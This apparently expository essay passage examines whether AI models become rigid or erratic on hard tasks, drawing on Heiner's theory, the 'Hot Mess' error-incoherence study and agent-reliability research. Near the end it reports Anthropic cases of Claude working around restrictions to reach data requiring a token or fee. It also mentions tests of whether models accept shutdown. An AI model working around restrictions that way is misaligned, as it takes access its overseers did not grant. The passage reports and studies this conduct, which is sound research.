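The observer can do better if the new situation was common in training. Suppose instead that 90 percent of the training patients had the relevant blood pressure. Of all the patients given A, 80 percent had that blood pressure and recovered. For B, the figure was 60 percent. The observer doesn't know how the remaining 10 percent would have responded at that blood pressure. In the worst case for A, none of them would recover with A and all of them would with B. A would then help 80 percent of patients and B 70 percent. A is therefore better by at least 10 percentage points, and the observer can rule out B.

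Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns only that its environment will change, but not how, an observer cannot rule out any of its possible decisions, whatever he has seen it do before.

They then relax the assumption that the agent optimizes perfectly. A bounded agent, in their sense, reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than some positive margin λ, so the observer must show a difference larger than λ to rule an option out. In the example, he can rule out treatment B if λ is 0.05 but not if it is 0.15. If he can rule out a decision for a bounded agent, he can also rule it out for a perfect one, but the reverse doesn't hold. A bounded agent is therefore weakly predictable in fewer situations, or at best in the same number.

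The apparent contradiction with Heiner comes from different assumptions about how an agent copes with its limits. Heiner's agent gives up actions that it would use badly, while the bounded agent of Bellot and colleagues keeps all its options and chooses imprecisely among those that seem about equally good. Imprecise choice is not itself a rule, so the bounded agent's limits make it predictable only if it also follows one, such as always giving treatment A unless B is clearly better.

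The two theories can also lead to opposite predictions about the same agent. When the file-tidying agent without a delete command finds a file that plainly should be deleted, an observer who assumes that it maximizes expected utility will expect it to delete the file. The agent will leave the file alone, as an observer who knows its repertoire will expect.

The imprecise agent's results may still be fairly predictable. It rejects any option that it rates more than λ worse than the best one, so by its own estimate it never loses more than λ on a decision. If λ is small, an observer may be unable to predict which treatment it will choose, but can expect one that it rates nearly as good as the best.

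Relaxing the other assumptions weakens prediction too. In the original medical example, the data guarantee only that treatment A is at most 0.4 worse than B. If the AI's beliefs about its training environment may be slightly wrong, this limit rises to 0.55. If the AI has learned a goal that merely resembles the one the observer measures, and the two agree in at least 90 percent of the cases where the patient recovers, the limit rises to 0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, he can't use his data to predict what the AI will choose. This gives some support to Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry about learned goals, but it also shows that an observer can make some predictions with only partial knowledge of them.

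A weak agent can also be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to imprecision. *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches among strategies that humans find hard to think about. Its choices might surprise us even if it made them consistently. A language model can also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Low competence makes such agents easier to predict only if they, or the people who run them, restrict what they do.

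## Whether AI models become rigid or erratic on tasks that are too hard for them

Heiner's argument suggests that a well-adapted agent will fall back on rules when a task is too hard for it. A language model might do this by giving a default answer or asking for help, or it might try something different each time. Researchers can test which it does by giving a model the same hard task many times and comparing the results.

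*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tests an idea from one of its co-authors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had questioned whether a superintelligent AI would consistently pursue a single goal, since humans are "apparently the smartest creatures on the planet" and are often a "hot mess" of inconsistent behavior. In his survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The smarter the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it. The impressions of eleven people are weak evidence, so Hägele and colleagues measured the behavior of AI models directly. They do not discuss Heiner's theory.

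### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

An agent's error has two parts. Bias is the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that is due to variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an answer is its squared distance from the right one, which is 0 for A and 2 for any other option. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their own average. Hägele and colleagues use a different measure of distance for their main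 multiple-choice results but found the same patterns with this one.

A model that picks each option equally often has an average answer of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). It is wrong three times in four, so its error is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Its bias² is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the remaining 0.75 of the error is variance. The table compares it with two other models.

| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Behavioral entropy (bits) |
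|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option 25% of the time | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

The first model is rigid and the second is erratic. The third is usually right and varies little, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its few mistakes depart from its usual answer. Error-incoherence therefore describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how often the model is wrong or how much its behavior varies overall.

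A model that has no idea of the answer could do better than any guess if the test let it state probabilities. If it gave every option 25 percent on every attempt, its error would be 0.75, half the random guesser's, and all of it would be bias. This response is like the general action in the Langlois–Miceli model because it does moderately well whichever answer is right.

Following a rule usually increases bias and reduces variance. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton defended simple heuristics on these grounds in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). A flexible method of prediction can fit almost any pattern, but when data are scarce it also fits random noise in the sample, so its predictions change a lot from one sample to the next. A simple rule ignores most of the information, which increases its bias but may reduce its variance enough to make its overall error smaller. Heiner likewise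 thought that imperfect agents can gain by ignoring information.

In Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument, variance comes from learning from different samples of data. Hägele and colleagues instead measure how much one trained model's answers to the same question vary. Even so, a model that fell back on a fixed rule whenever a question was too hard would show high bias and low variance on their measure.

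### Results from repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba with up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

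Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held for all the models and kinds of task. The models were also less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which suggests those questions were harder for them. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

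Question difficulty does not fully explain the pattern. When Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. But an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong, so this comparison doesn't show that extra reasoning makes a model erratic. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

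The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where bias shrank faster than variance. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions.

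In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size of the models again reduced bias more than variance. The smaller models eventually strayed from the correct path and stalled, which lowered their variance. They did become rigid when the task was too hard for them, but stalling didn't help them, whereas following one of Heiner's rules would have.

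Averaging several answers made the errors more consistent. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the random guesser in the table, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to about 0.19 and the error from 1.5 to about 0.94. Averaging works for answers to questions but is often impractical for actions. For example, the operator of the file-tidying agent cannot average four attempts if one has permanently deleted a file.

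### Why the models did not fall back on a rule

Variance made up more of the models' error on hard questions, whereas bias would have if they had behaved like Heiner's well-adapted agents. Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models to give a probability for each option on GPQA, so these models had a safe fallback of answering 25 percent for every option when they didn't know the answer. The results look more like the behavior of Bellot and colleagues' imprecise agent, which keeps all its options and chooses loosely among them.

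But this is not strong evidence against Heiner, because his prediction applies to agents that selection or learning has adapted to their limits. Training may not have restricted these models to a small repertoire of responses. A language model normally writes by drawing each word, or part of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so its answers will vary unless training has made one of them nearly certain.

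Ordinary multiple-choice tests also do little to reward following a rule. On questions with four options, a model that can't tell which answer is right will average 25 percent whether it guesses at random or always picks B. If a wrong answer is scored no worse than a blank one, the loss l in the reliability condition is zero, and so is the tolerance limit. Any answer with some chance of being right is then worth including in the repertoire. A model trained with this scoring would learn to guess. Researchers could test Heiner's mechanism by penalizing wrong answers during training and checking whether the model became more likely to decline hard questions.

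The study also compares results rather than the steps that led to them. A model might use the same method on every physics problem and make a different mistake each time, like the commuter who always pays for a traffic report but takes different routes. Its answers would be erratic even though it followed a rule.

### Criticism of the Hot Mess study

The main published criticism is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. It argues that "incoherence" suggests a muddled agent with no stable goals, while the study measures only the proportion of error due to variance. By that measure, a model with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent and still be very good at pursuing a goal its developers did not want, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

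The second example also matters for Heiner's theory, because the broken model and a sensible rule-follower both have zero variance. We therefore can't conclude from low error-incoherence alone that a model has adapted to its limits. We would also need to know that the model does better with its rule than without it.

The post's author also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. The author argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that some of the apparent exceptions look like noise. The small models in the artificial task failed because they lacked ability, the author adds, so their bias doesn't show whether a superintelligent AI would pursue the wrong goal. These criticisms mostly don't affect the finding that incoherence increases with the length of a task, and the author accepts that the researchers could have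 honestly reported it.

In a reply under the post, one of the researchers agreed with some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the result about long tasks their most robust finding and describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still regard the study as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. That conclusion extrapolates far beyond multiple-choice questions and unit tests, which have known right answers. They acknowledge in the summary that their method reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals.

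### Consistency across repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, address a question similar to the Hot Mess study's, though they do not repeat that study. They tested 15 newer models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on 26 simulated customer-service tasks. They turned off random sampling where they could, but the results still varied. Small differences in how computers round numbers and schedule calculations can cause two runs to produce different results.

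If a model succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better.

As GAIA tasks became harder, outcome consistency usually rose steadily in some models and fell steadily in others. A rise need not mean that a model has found a rule, since a model that fails every time also gets a consistency score of 1. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 12 tasks every time and another 12 only some of the time. It failed the other 63 on every run, so its results were easiest to predict on tasks it could not do. Such figures are unstable. Scores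 varied between runs on 25 percent of the 87 tasks, but in a repeat test of 50 tasks from the same set, they varied on 46 percent.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared agents' steps, which is closer to what Heiner was writing about. From run to run, the agents chose similar types of action but in varying orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have several ways to solve a task. In Heiner's terms, a wider repertoire makes actions less predictable. This finding fits his theory best, although nobody has shown that the smaller models gave up actions they would have used badly.

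Other results fit Heiner's theory less well. On hard GAIA tasks, Gemini and many Claude models took more actions instead of falling back on a short routine, and most models became less predictable in how much time and computation they used. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes three possible sources of variation between runs: randomness in the model or its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan. Only changes of plan would directly reflect a wide repertoire.

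An agent also has to recognize when a task is too hard before it can fall back on a rule at the right time. Asking a person for help has its own reliability ratio, which is 1 if the agent asks as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models' ratings matched their overall success rates better, but on GAIA these models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

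Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee. We can't tell from these cases whether models become rigid or erratic, because Anthropic selected them for being unintended. To estimate how often Claude falls back on a safe action, we would also need to know how many times it met a restriction and stopped. We also can't tell whether Claude works around restrictions habitually, which an observer could learn to expect, or only occasionally.

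### How well people predict an AI

A consistent agent may still be hard for people to predict. Kandul and colleagues ran an early test of this with 119 participants and a video game called lunar lander, in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. The participants played 30 rounds themselves, then watched recorded landing attempts by an AI and by a human. They saw the first half to three quarters of each attempt and guessed whether it would succeed.

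Participants who knew which player they were watching correctly predicted 62 percent of the AI's successful landings and 54 percent of its failures, compared with 70 and 66 percent for the human player. The AI was also harder to predict when participants did not know who was flying. On average, they believed they had predicted both players about equally well.

Kandul and colleagues had adjusted the game so that the AI and humans performed equally well, so greater competence does not explain the gap. They attribute it to the AI's technique. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground to the landing pad, whereas humans often steadied the ship in the center before descending. The AI's approach was regular but unfamiliar. Heiner's argument assumes that an observer can learn an agent's rules, but these participants had little chance to do so because nobody told them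 whether their guesses were right.

The experiment also tested whether participants could predict outcomes rather than actions. A participant might have learned to expect the slide without being able to tell whether it would end between the flags.
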